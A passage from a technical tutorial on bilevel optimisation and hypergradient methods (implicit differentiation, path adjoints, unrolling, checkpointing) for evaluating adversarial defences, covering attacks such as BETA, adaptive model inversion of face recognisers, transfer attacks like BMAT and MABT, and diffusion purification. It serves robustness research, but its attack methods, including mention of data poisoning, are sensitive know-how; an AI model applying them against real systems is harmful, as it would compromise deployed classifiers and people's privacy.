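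The basic conjugate gradient method requires a symmetric matrix. Hessians are symmetric, but the system is generally not symmetric when the follower runs some other iteration, such as applying a network layer until its output settles. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) uses the Neumann series for neural networks because earlier work had found it more stable. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) replaces the Hessian with a structured approximation that can be inverted quickly but loses some accuracy.

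### An adjoint that runs back along the path

The word "adjoint" causes a lot of confusion because it has more than one meaning. In implicit differentiation it means the single vector $v$, computed at the solution. In work on differential equations it usually means a time-varying quantity that the software computes backwards along the solver's path. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) notes that prominent works in that field have used "the adjoint method" for two different procedures. One differentiates the continuous equation and then breaks the result into steps, and the other breaks the equation into steps before differentiating.

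Naveiro and Ríos Insua start from the continuous equation. They replace the follower's optimisation with a *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient ascent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial b},\qquad b(0)=0,$$

which runs until a large time $T$. They want the derivative of $F(a,b(T))$ without computing $s(t)=db(t)/da$, the sensitivity of the whole path. To get rid of it they add a term that is always zero:

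$$\mathcal{L}=F\big(a,b(T)\big)+\int_0^T\lambda(t)\left[\frac{db}{dt}-\frac{\partial G}{\partial b}\right]dt.$$

The bracket is zero along the path, so $\mathcal{L}$ equals $F$ and has the same derivative for any choice of $\lambda$. Differentiating with respect to $a$ turns the integrand into $\lambda\,(ds/dt-M-Hs)$. Integration by parts then moves the time derivative from $s$ to $\lambda$, and since the starting point is fixed, $s(0)=0$. The remaining terms in $s$ are

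$$\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial b}+\lambda(T)\right]s(T)\;-\;\int_0^T\left[\frac{d\lambda}{dt}+\lambda H\right]s\,dt.$$

Since $\lambda$ is free, they choose it to make both brackets zero:

$$\lambda(T)=-\frac{\partial F}{\partial b},\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=-\lambda H,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dF}{da}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}-\int_0^T\lambda M\,dt.$$

The value of $\lambda$ is known at the end of the path, so the computation runs backwards from there. In discrete steps, their backward algorithm is:

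1. Run $T$ steps of gradient ascent on $G$ and store every $b_t$.
2. Set $\lambda_T=-\partial F/\partial b$ at $b_T$, and start the gradient $g$ at $\partial F/\partial a$.
3. For $t=T-1$ down to 0, subtract $\eta\lambda_{t+1}M$ from $g$ and set $\lambda_t=\lambda_{t+1}(I+\eta H)$, evaluating $M$ and $H$ at $b_{t+1}$.
4. Return $g$.

In the example with two steps, the path is 0, 0.6, 0.84, so $\lambda_2=2\times0.84=1.68$. The first backward step takes $g$ from −7 to −8.008 and shrinks the adjoint to 0.672. The second takes $g$ to −8.411.

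If the flow has settled near its optimum for long enough, the integral of the path adjoint $\lambda$ over time approaches the linear system's solution $v$, which here is 1/3.

### Why a discretised adjoint may be inexact

Step 3 evaluates $H$ and $M$ at $b_{t+1}$, but the exact derivative of the forward step from $b_t$ to $b_{t+1}$ requires them at $b_t$, because that step used the gradient at $b_t$. *A Memory-Efficient Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Framework Based on High-Level Adjoint Differentiation* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) analyses this mismatch for the forward Euler method, of which gradient ascent is an instance. The mismatch adds an error at each step that is at most proportional to the square of the step size. The error is zero when the dynamics are linear, as in the example, where $H$ and $M$ are constant.

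The mismatch becomes visible if the follower's payoff also contains the term $-b^4/4$. Two steps then lead to 0.6 and 0.818. The exact derivative of those steps gives a hypergradient of −8.27, while the backward algorithm as written gives −8.18, which understates the indirect effect by about 7%. *ANODE* (2019) describes the same error in neural networks, where backpropagation wrongly uses a network's output in place of its input. According to *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2020), the two gradients agree only if the software solves both the forward and the adjoint equation accurately. Evaluating $H$ and $M$ at $b_t$ removes the error.

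A more dangerous shortcut saves memory by reconstructing the path backwards instead of storing it. Naveiro and Ríos Insua mention the option of undoing the updates one at a time, which introduces some numerical error. The error can be large when the solver converges quickly. Each step in the example shrinks the distance to the solution to 0.4 of what it was, so undoing a step multiplies the distance, and any rounding error in it, by 2.5. An error of one part in ten million grows to the size of the answer after about 18 steps. The dispute over image-cleaning defences that Lee and Kim addressed also arose from doubts about the accuracy of a continuous adjoint.

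### Differentiating the steps themselves

*Unrolling* treats the follower's $T$ steps as an ordinary program and applies the chain rule to each. The sensitivity $S_t=db_t/da$ follows the recursion

$$S_{t+1}=(I+\eta H)\,S_t+\eta M,$$

with $H$ and $M$ at $b_t$. In the example $S$ starts at 0 and passes through 0.6 and 0.84, and after $T$ steps it equals $1-0.4^T$. At $a=1$ this happens to be the value of $b_T$ too, so the unrolled hypergradient is

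$$-7-2\,(1-0.4^T)^2.$$

One step gives −7.72 and five give −8.96.

In *forward mode*, software updates $S_t$ as the solver runs and stores no history, but at every step it must update the sensitivity to each of the leader's variables. *Reverse mode* starts from the vector $\partial F/\partial b$ at the last step and multiplies backwards through the steps. The amount of computation barely depends on how many variables the leader has, but reverse mode needs every intermediate state, in reverse order. Both modes give the same gradient apart from rounding. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) puts the computation for a derivative step at 2 to 2.5 times that of an ordinary step for one direction in forward mode, and 3 to 4 times in reverse mode.

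When Naveiro and Ríos Insua added dimensions to the example, forward mode's running time grew linearly, while reverse mode's stayed roughly constant. They considered forward mode impractical for the much larger wine problem and did not run it. An attacker who alters thousands of pixels will almost always want reverse mode. Forward mode suits an attack with a few adjustable numbers, such as the position and brightness of a sticker.

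The starting point $b_0$ can also affect the hypergradient. Many cleaning defences start their solver from the submitted image, so $b_0$ depends on $a$ and $S_0$ is not zero. Suppose the solver in the example starts from $b_0=2a$ and takes one step, to $1.4a$. The correct hypergradient at $a=1$ is then −10.92, but code that treats the starting point as a constant returns −8.68 without any error message.

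### Time, memory and REPLAY

The following comparison of computational requirements is for a solver that takes $T$ steps, with $n$ variables for the leader and $m$ for the follower. The linear solver takes $k$ steps, and $r$ is a setting of REPLAY, a memory-saving method.

| Method | Work besides the solver's own run | Stored | What it differentiates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | $k$ Hessian-vector products | the final state | the exact best response |
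| Discretised path adjoint | $T$ backward steps | $T$ states | the gradient flow, approximately |
| Reverse unrolling | $T$ backward steps | $T$ states | the steps that ran |
| Reverse unrolling with REPLAY | $T$ backward steps and about $\log_r T$ reruns | about $r\log_r T$ states | the steps that ran |
| Forward unrolling | about $n$ products per step | the current state and an $m\times n$ matrix | the steps that ran |

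Lack of memory is usually what stops people from unrolling. In a text-classification experiment by Grazzi and colleagues, reverse unrolling exceeded the 11 gigabytes of memory on their graphics card somewhere between 50 and 100 inner steps. The problem is much worse when the follower's response is a whole training run, as in data poisoning. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that ordinary automatic differentiation records every elementary operation, which would take terabytes even for a toy model trained on handwritten digits. Storing only the state after each training step, and differentiating one step at a time, takes much less memory but still requires keeping thousands of copies of the model.

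Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores few states and recomputes the others when needed, a general technique called *checkpointing*. Suppose a training run passes through 1,000 states and $r=10$. REPLAY trains once and keeps states 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. It then restarts from state 900 and keeps 900, 910 and so on up to 990. It restarts again from 990 and keeps the ten consecutive states up to 999. It differentiates backwards through those ten, deletes them, restarts from 980 and continues. It never holds more than about 30 states, and the repeated training adds up to about three extra runs.

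The replayed training must match the original exactly, so the software has to fix the order of the data and all random numbers. A metagradient also requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate takes two to three times as many operations as a normal one. They used REPLAY to compute exact metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters, and the uses they found for these metagradients included poisoning training data.

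REPLAY's schedule is simple, but it recomputes more steps than necessary. Zhang and Zhao give a formula for the minimum number of recomputed steps when memory is limited. For 1,000 steps and 30 stored states, the minimum is 1,473, about half of what REPLAY needs. With 10 stored states, it rises to 2,637.

### How accurate the results are

If the goal is the gradient at the exact best response, every method that stops early has an error. In the example at $a=1$, implicit differentiation evaluated at the solver's current point, with the linear system solved exactly, does slightly better than unrolling:

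| Solver steps | Unrolling | Implicit differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.00 | −7.00 |
| 1 | −7.72 | −8.20 |
| 2 | −8.41 | −8.68 |
| 5 | −8.96 | −8.98 |
| Limit | −9.00 | −9.00 |

Grazzi and colleagues proved general bounds for followers whose solver is a *contraction*, meaning that every step brings any two starting points closer together by at least a factor $q<1$. For unrolling through $T$ steps,

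$$\text{error}\le\left(c_1+c_2\frac{T}{q}+c_3\right)q^T.$$

For implicit differentiation with the same solver and $k$ terms of the Neumann series,

$$\text{error}\le\left(c_1+c_2\frac{1-q^k}{1-q}\right)q^T+c_3\,q^k.$$

The constants depend on how smooth the two objectives are. Both bounds eventually shrink geometrically, but the factor on $c_2$ is smaller for implicit differentiation. With $q=0.9$ and 50 steps of each kind, that factor is about 10, compared with about 56 for unrolling.

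These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that implicit differentiation is always better, but the experiments of Grazzi and colleagues mostly agree with them. On four synthetic problems, conjugate gradients gave the most accurate hypergradients on average, followed by the Neumann series and then unrolling. Hypergradient accuracy had less effect on the final result. In the text-classification problem with 50 inner steps, conjugate gradients reduced the leader's loss to 0.64, compared with 0.84 for the Neumann series and 0.89 for unrolling, but the resulting classifier was slightly less accurate on test data, at 63.1% compared with 64.4% and 64.2% for the other two methods. The methods hardly differed on two other data sets.

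When a leader and follower have different objectives, the error in the gradient from implicit differentiation is generally proportional to the error in the inner solution. Ablin and colleagues' faster, squared rate applies when the two sides share one objective. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) derives a proportional bound whose constant contains a term in $1/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ measures the curvature of the follower's objective. A response that looks accurate can therefore still give a poor gradient when that objective is nearly flat around it.

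Unrolling also has a problem called the "curse of unrolling", in which the solver's answer can improve with every step while its derivative gets worse for a while. Mehmood and colleagues' bound on the derivative error contains a term proportional to $T\rho^{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of solver steps and $\rho$ is the contraction factor. For $\rho=0.95$, $T\rho^{T-1}$ rises from 1 at the first step to about 7.5 near the twentieth, and only drops below 1 again at step 89. They recommend leaving the early steps out of the differentiation or starting the solver near the previous solution. With a budget that covers 500 solver steps and their derivatives, dropping 100 derivative steps leaves room for 300 more solver steps.

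A tester should be careful with this advice, because Mehmood and colleagues measure the error against the derivative of the exact solution. If a defence runs 40 steps from a fresh start on every input, unrolling all 40 steps gives the exact derivative of what the defence computes, and leaving out the early steps removes part of the gradient.

Very long unrolls can also fail numerically. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) compares unrolled estimates with the true hypergradient at 225 points, using 100 random starts at each. The estimates at first pointed in nearly the right direction but drifted away from it as the number of steps grew. The paper's explanation is that unrolling multiplies together an ever longer chain of matrices, which becomes numerically unstable. This doesn't contradict the bounds above, which assume a contraction and exact arithmetic.

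Unrolling and implicit differentiation coincide when the solver starts at the exact solution and the tester treats that starting point as a constant. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) shows that, in this case, unrolling $k$ gradient steps gives the same hypergradient as $k$ terms of the Neumann series. For example, one step from $b=1$ gives −8.2 with either method. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* adds that the result approaches the exact implicit gradient as the number of steps goes to infinity.

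### Doing without second derivatives

All of these methods use second derivatives of the follower's objective, at least in products with vectors. Since 2022 a growing line of work has tried to avoid them. *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes an estimator by Kwon and colleagues that needs only gradients. The leader solves the follower's problem twice, once as it stands and once with the leader's own payoff mixed in:

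$$b_c=\arg\max_b\ \big[F(a,b)+c\,G(a,b)\big],$$

where $c$ is a large number. The estimate compares how $G$ depends on $a$ at the two solutions:

$$\nabla_a F\approx\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}(a,b_c)+c\left[\frac{\partial G}{\partial a}(a,b_c)-\frac{\partial G}{\partial a}(a,b^*)\right].$$

In the example, the estimate is −8.5 for $c=1$, −8.94 for $c=10$ and −8.99 for $c=100$. But a larger $c$ makes the estimate more sensitive to solver error, because $c$ multiplies a small difference. An error of 0.01 in one of the two solutions shifts the estimate by 0.6 at $c=10$ and by 6 at $c=100$.

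Constraints make such estimates slower to compute. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) reports that earlier gradient-only methods needed time proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ when the follower had inequality constraints, such as a permitted range for pixel values. Its method identifies which constraints hold with equality near the solution and treats only those as fixed, which reduces the time to the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. *On Second-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) argues that many penalty methods have a more basic problem, because the true objective need not be flat where the substitute objective is. An attack could stall at such a point and make the defence look stronger than it is.

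There are also limits to how fast any such method can be. *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2026) cites a lower bound for problems with noisy gradients that grows as $\kappa^{4.5}/\epsilon^4$, so doubling the condition number $\kappa$ multiplies the bound by about 23. These methods are most useful when the follower has so many variables that Hessian-vector products become a bottleneck. Against a defence that takes a few dozen steps on one image, the products are usually fast enough to compute, and the extra approximation has little benefit.

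### When the conditions fail

Implicit differentiation assumes that the solver has reached the solution, that $H$ is invertible there and that the follower's objective is smooth. If the solver stops early, implicit differentiation may return the derivative of neither the defence as it ran nor the exact best response. After one solver step in the example, it returns −8.2, while the derivative is −7.72 for the defence as it ran and −9 for the exact best response.

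$H$ is not invertible when the follower's objective is flat in some direction. For example, a follower with two variables and payoff $-3(b_1+b_2-a)^2$ has a best response that fixes only their sum. If the leader cares about $b_1$ alone, $Hv=\partial F/\partial b$ has no solution, and conjugate gradients can break down on it. Gradient ascent from a fixed starting point still gives a definite response. It changes both variables equally, so unrolling it returns the correct sensitivity of one half for $b_1$ once the solver has converged. A solver with different step sizes for the two variables would have a different sensitivity. The weights that a retrained neural network ends up with depend on the solver in the same way.

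Limits on the follower's choice break the smoothness assumption. If $b$ cannot exceed 0.5, then at $a=1$ the response stays at 0.5 when $a$ changes a little, so the correct hypergradient is just the direct term, −7. The formula for an interior optimum would still include a term for $b$ changing with $a$, and would give −8. Differentiating through the clipped steps gives the correct value, as does implicit differentiation applied to the clipped update instead of to $\partial G/\partial b=0$.

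Implicit differentiation also does not account for anything that affects the optimization path but not the solution. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of the learning rate, which changes the trained model but does not appear in the training loss. For the same reason, implicit differentiation leaves out the effect of a submitted image on the starting point of a cleaning procedure that stops early.

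Unrolling depends on fewer assumptions, but it differentiates whatever the solver computes, even if the solver diverges. With a step size of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the solver in the example overshoots by more at each step. After ten steps the unrolled hypergradient is about −1,567, which is the correct derivative of the diverging computation. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training runs were often infinite and generally unhelpful, and they had to modify the training procedure to get useful ones. Even so, unrolling tends to work better than implicit methods when the solver is unstable. Grazzi and colleagues trained models whose output is the fixed point of a repeated layer, without forcing that layer to be a contraction. The implicit methods were unstable at all but a few learning rates, and unrolling was less affected.

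In simulations, Shu and colleagues found that differentiating the executed steps helped mostly when the solver had the fewest iterations. Many test-time defences take only a few steps, so the choice of gradient can have a large effect on an attack. Suppose the follower in the example solves its problem fully, but the leader differentiates through only one step from zero. The leader's gradient reaches zero at $a\approx-9.7$, where the true payoff is −26.5. The best achievable payoff is 12.25, and even $a=0$ would have given 0. Now suppose the follower takes only that one step. The leader's best choice is then $a\approx-9.7$, with a payoff of 34.0, while a leader who uses the exact best-response gradient stops at $a=-3.5$ and gets 20.1.

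## Testing a model that does not react to the attack

The most common model to test is a classifier whose weights stay fixed after training. The attacker moves last, so an ordinary gradient is enough. The attack can still be weak if its loss rewards the wrong changes, its steps are too small, or its search starts in a bad place and stops too soon.

### Why a higher loss can miss the error

Robust accuracy is based on a count of errors, which jumps from 0 to 1 on each input and is flat everywhere else. Because the count has no useful gradient, attackers maximize a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitute suits the defender better than the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy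 is an upper bound on the error count, so a defender who lowers it also limits the errors. An attacker who raises it has no guarantee of causing errors, because the bound can rise while the error count stays at zero.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The classifier's answer is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 49% and a single wrong class 51%. The answer is then wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will prefer the first perturbation.

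Robey and colleagues also give an example small enough to check by hand. A classifier gives the point $(x_1,x_2)$ the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$ for its three classes. At the input $(0,-1)$, the first class, which is correct, scores 1 and the others score 0. The attacker may move the point by up to 0.8 in any direction. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where it is about 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. A diagonal move to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the third class wins, although cross-entropy is only about 0.92. A test that maximises cross-entropy would therefore wrongly rate this input as safe, even with a perfect optimiser and exact gradients.

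Their remedy is to maximise the margin by which a wrong class $j$ beats the correct class $y$,

$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta),$$

where $f_j$ is the score of class $j$. The model is wrong whenever one of these margins is positive. Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

1. Start a separate perturbation $\delta_j$ for each wrong class.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise $M_j$, clipping $\delta_j$ back into the budget after each one.
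3. Return the perturbation with the largest margin.

Earlier researchers had found that attacking every wrong class in turn works well, but their theory covered only linear classifiers. Robey and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, if every margin is maximised exactly, the attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. BETA takes only a few dozen steps on a function with many local peaks, so an adversarial example may still exist when it fails to find one.

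BETA was tested on nine of the top CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 30 steps per class. The most robust model kept an accuracy of 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack reduced accuracy further than BETA on all nine models, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, or 3 to 17 images in 10,000. BETA was about five times as fast on average. However, AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD, limited to the same 30 steps, matched BETA on one model and slightly beat it on the other eight. BETA is therefore a faster approximation to the standard test, but not a stronger attack.

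BETA's advantage over plain PGD is larger. On a smaller network trained against PGD, 10-step PGD left 46.7% accuracy, 40-step PGD left 45.9% and 10-step BETA left 43.6%. BETA computed more gradients than either, about 90 per image, because it took ten steps for each of nine wrong classes. But quadrupling PGD's steps lowered accuracy by less than one point, so extra computation on the same loss probably explains little of the difference. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the full version of BETA would need 999 searches per image.

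### Adapting the loss and the step size

Similar changes had a much larger effect in a recent test of privacy defences. In a *model inversion* attack, someone with access to a face recogniser's weights tries to reconstruct what the people in its training data look like. The attacker searches through the inputs of an image generator until the recogniser identifies the generated face as a chosen person. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) observed that researchers often test defences against such attacks with one method, PPA, at its published settings. Their own test kept the generator and trained models unchanged, but replaced PPA's loss and multiplied its initial learning rate by ten.

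One of the two replacement losses is plain cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to the target person's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that person. At $p=0.999$ the gradient is only 0.001, and the search can stall. The other loss borrows an idea from a defence called NegLS. It uses a target "probability" of about 1.05, which the model can never reach, so the gradient at the same $p$ is still about 0.051. Despite the risk of stalling, plain cross-entropy worked better on some models.

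For each model, Smith and colleagues used the result of the strongest of the three attacks. On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, they measured the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person. This share rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for NegLS and from 40.1% to 87.3% for Trap-MID, another defence. NegLS leaked the least of the eight practical defences under the standard attack but ranked fifth under the strongest attack. Trap-MID leaked more under the strongest attack than an undefended model did under the standard one. Across two data sets, the new attacks recovered more from 25 of 26 models with the same architecture.

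Not all of this increase is due to adaptation. Smith and colleagues applied the same two recipes to every model, and the undefended one also leaked more, its rate rising from 82.3% to 96.9%. So the standard settings were somewhat weak in general. But the increase for NegLS was four times as large in percentage points, which suggests that this defence had mainly obstructed one particular search. The effect also depended on the data. On CelebA, a second collection of faces, the NegLS rate rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

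The measured leakage also depended on which classifier scored the images. When Smith and colleagues rescored the same reconstructed FaceScrub images with an adversarially trained classifier, the measured leakage of one model rose from 43.0% to 90.1%, while that of the undefended model fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. A tester who relies on another model to score an attack should check the results with a second scoring model.

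The models' weights were fixed, and these attacks needed only a different loss and larger steps, with no hypergradient, to expose leakage that the standard attack had missed.

### Hypergradients in training

Hypergradients appear in research on frozen classifiers mostly during training, before the weights are frozen. At that stage, the defender can be the leader and a simulated attacker the follower.

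Zuo and colleagues' method, SALT, penalises a language model when a small perturbation of the word representations changes the model's output. SALT starts with a random perturbation and takes a few gradient steps to increase this penalty. It unrolls those steps, so each weight update accounts for how the perturbation would change in response.

The perturbation affects only the penalty, which the model is trained to lower and the simulated attacker is designed to raise. By the envelope result, the indirect term would be zero if the attacker found the exact worst case. SALT's indirect term is nonzero because its attacker stops early, and one or two steps were enough in the experiments. Zuo and colleagues deliberately keep the number of steps small because they want accuracy on ordinary text, which an overly strong attacker makes harder to fit.

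On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, SALT averaged 84.5, compared with 83.8 for the best competing method and 81.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Zuo and colleagues also ran a small robustness test on Adversarial NLI, a collection of examples that people wrote using feedback from a model. SALT scored 49.3% on the development set, and the best competing method scored 47.8%. This is a fixed attack, because the examples were written before SALT existed.

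Fast-BAT, by contrast, aims at robustness. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from Fast-AT, a form of adversarial training that reduces computation by replacing the many steps of PGD with a single one. That step uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If a change in the weights raises a pixel's gradient from 0.30 to 0.31, its sign is still positive and the step stays the same. The derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the indirect term disappears. A tester who unrolls a defence that takes signed steps will have the same problem and see only the influence that passes through the starting point.

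Fast-BAT drops the sign. Its simulated attacker solves a simplified problem, with a linear approximation of the loss and a quadratic penalty on the size of the step, which has the exact solution

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\Pi\Big(z-\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,z)\Big).$$

Here $z$ is the starting perturbation, $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is the loss that the attacker minimises, $1/\lambda$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips the result to the budget. Zhang and colleagues differentiate this solution implicitly. A pixel at the limit of its budget contributes nothing to the derivative, and every other pixel contributes a product of second derivatives. To avoid inverting a matrix, they assume the loss has no curvature with respect to the pixels, which is roughly true of networks built from piecewise linear units.

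The following results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Fast-AT-GA is Fast-AT with an extra penalty to stabilise training, and PGD-2 is adversarial training with two PGD steps.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Under PGD (50 steps, 10 restarts) | Under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.4% | 45.5% | 41.9% | 23.1 |
| PGD-2 | 82.0% | 44.6% | 41.7% | not listed |
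| Fast-AT-GA | 79.7% | 47.3% | 43.2% | 75.3 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 61.4 |

Fast-BAT produced the most robust model, but it is unclear how much the hypergradient contributed. Zhang and colleagues give the indirect term its own learning rate, and their settings for this budget reduce its weight in the update to about 0.5% of what it would be in the true hypergradient. Fast-BAT also differs from Fast-AT by dropping the sign and taking a preliminary step to choose $z$. Zhang and colleagues do report that a suitable weight on the indirect term helps prevent *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a model trained against large perturbations suddenly loses its robustness.

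The table is more informative about ordinary attacks. PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts computes 500 gradients per image, yet AutoAttack left every model about three to four points less accurate than PGD did. With a budget of 16/255 in both training and testing, Fast-AT's accuracy was 21.8% under PGD and 12.5% under AutoAttack, a gap of more than nine points. Restarting the same search many times was less effective than varying the loss and the kind of search, as AutoAttack does.

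Robey and colleagues also trained models against BETA. They describe the problem as bilevel, but their algorithm treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights, so it uses no hypergradient. Training against BETA avoided the drop in accuracy under attack that is common late in training. For a model trained against 10-step BETA, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 45.7% at the best checkpoint and 45.4% at the last. For a model trained against PGD, it fell from 46.7% to 39.9%.

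As in the wine experiment, these hypergradients were used only in training, not in the test, so the results are not evidence that the simulated attacker would make a strong test. Such an attacker can even be very weak. Robey and colleagues trained one network against a single signed-gradient step. The final version classified 94.2% of images correctly under that attack, more than the 75.4% it classified correctly without any attack. Ten-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

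### Attacks with an upper level of their own

An attacker can also set up a bilevel problem when the model under test does not react. This happens in *transfer attacks*, where the attacker cannot see the target model, so computes the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate. The attack's upper level chooses the perturbation from which the search starts, and its lower level runs the search.

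Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, built an attack of this kind called BMAT. Each round has these steps:

1. Restore the surrogate's original weights and begin at the current starting perturbation.
2. For several steps, change the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss, and at the same time change the surrogate's weights to lower it.
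3. Measure the resulting perturbation on a second model that the attacker also holds, and estimate the hypergradient with respect to the starting perturbation, using conjugate gradients to solve the linear system.
4. Move the starting perturbation one signed step in the direction that increases the damage to the second model.

After a few rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary attack on the surrogate, starting from the perturbation BMAT found. Step 2 favours perturbations that still work on a model learning to resist them, because these may also work on unfamiliar models.

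Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and attacked ten other ImageNet classifiers. Adding BMAT to 24 existing attack combinations raised their success rates by an average of 23% (relative). They also compared attacks by the number of backward passes, each computing one gradient. RAP searches for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, and BETAK is an earlier bilevel attack from a group with some of the same researchers.

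| Attack | Backward passes | Average success | Memory (GB) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 8.2% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| PGD | 40 | 8.0% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| RAP | 400 | 9.7% | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| BETAK | 40 | 12.1% | 22.7 | 6.4 |
| BMAT | 40 | 15.0% | 7.9 | 4.6 |

More PGD steps did not help, because they fitted the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. A stronger baseline, which combines momentum with random resizing of the image, had an average success rate of 39.5%, and BMAT raised this to 46.5%. BMAT's second model was a randomised copy of the surrogate, so the gain did not depend on access to another architecture. BMAT took about four times as long per image (1.49 seconds instead of 0.35) and used three times the memory.

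These gains are hard to attribute to an accurate hypergradient. The starting perturbation affects only the path of the search and does not appear in the lower-level objective. Implicit differentiation ignores that path, so the mixed second derivative in the formula, taken literally, would be zero. If the software instead treats the starting and final perturbations as the same variable, the second derivatives cancel, leaving an ordinary gradient on the second model.

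An ablation on image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene, also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Adding only the hypergradient step to a momentum attack lowered a convolutional network's score from 6.5 to 4.6 but raised a transformer's from 38.8 to 40.1. Adapting the surrogate's weights as well lowered the transformer's score to 38.4 but raised the convolutional network's to 5.3.

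A month later, the same three researchers dropped the second derivatives altogether. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) explicitly treats the starting perturbation and the current one as interchangeable, which leaves only first-order gradients. Its attack, MABT, also applies a simple operation, by default resizing, to each altered image before the surrogate evaluates it. Plain PGD succeeded 15.2% of the time on the paper's twelve target models. The bilevel part and resizing helped about equally on their own, raising this to 20.0% and 20.2%, and using both raised it to 28.6%. BETAK, which uses higher-order gradients and a second architecture, reached 21.0%.

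Most of the targets in these experiments had no defence. Three of BMAT's ten classifiers had been trained with an older form of adversarial training, which used altered images from other networks. BMAT raised PGD's success rate against these three from 5.6–10.3% to 7.6–14.0%. The MABT experiments added five defences, including JPEG compression, a denoiser and random resizing with padding. The average success rate against these five was 12.6% for PGD and 22.2% for MABT. None of these defences learns from the attack or solves a new optimisation problem for each input.

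Transfer attacks are useful for estimating what an outsider could do, but we learn little about the worst case when they fail. Against random resizing with padding, MABT succeeded only 13.9% of the time, barely more than PGD's 12.1%. But Athalye and colleagues had reduced a defence of the same kind to 0% accuracy using a white-box attack with EOT.

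## Testing defences that run an iterative solver on each input

Some defended models run a computation of up to hundreds of steps on every input before they classify it, and the attacker's gradient has to account for that computation. Researchers have most directly compared ways to obtain this gradient on image cleaners built from diffusion models and on networks whose output is the solution of an equation.

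### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove random noise. DiffPure, a defence that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts such a model in front of an ordinary classifier. It handles each submitted image $x$ as follows:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ in a single step, $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$.
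2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each one, a neural network estimates the remaining noise, and the software subtracts part of it and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

For CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to level 100 of the model's 1,000 noise levels, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.9. Diffusion models usually store colour values between −1 and 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. Step 1 hardly shrinks this perturbation but adds much larger noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. More noise would hide the perturbation better but also destroy more of the picture.

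The purifier moves after the attacker, but its response is the output of 100 partly random steps, not the optimum of a stated objective, so implicit differentiation has no optimality condition to use. The attacker can instead replace the purifier with the identity function, as BPDA does, unroll its steps, or use the path adjoint of the continuous equation that the steps approximate.

Ordinary unrolling of 100 passes through a large network takes too much memory. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 passes on a 40-gigabyte graphics card. The DiffPure paper used the path adjoint instead to save memory, and measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reports that the best defences without diffusion models reached about 65%.

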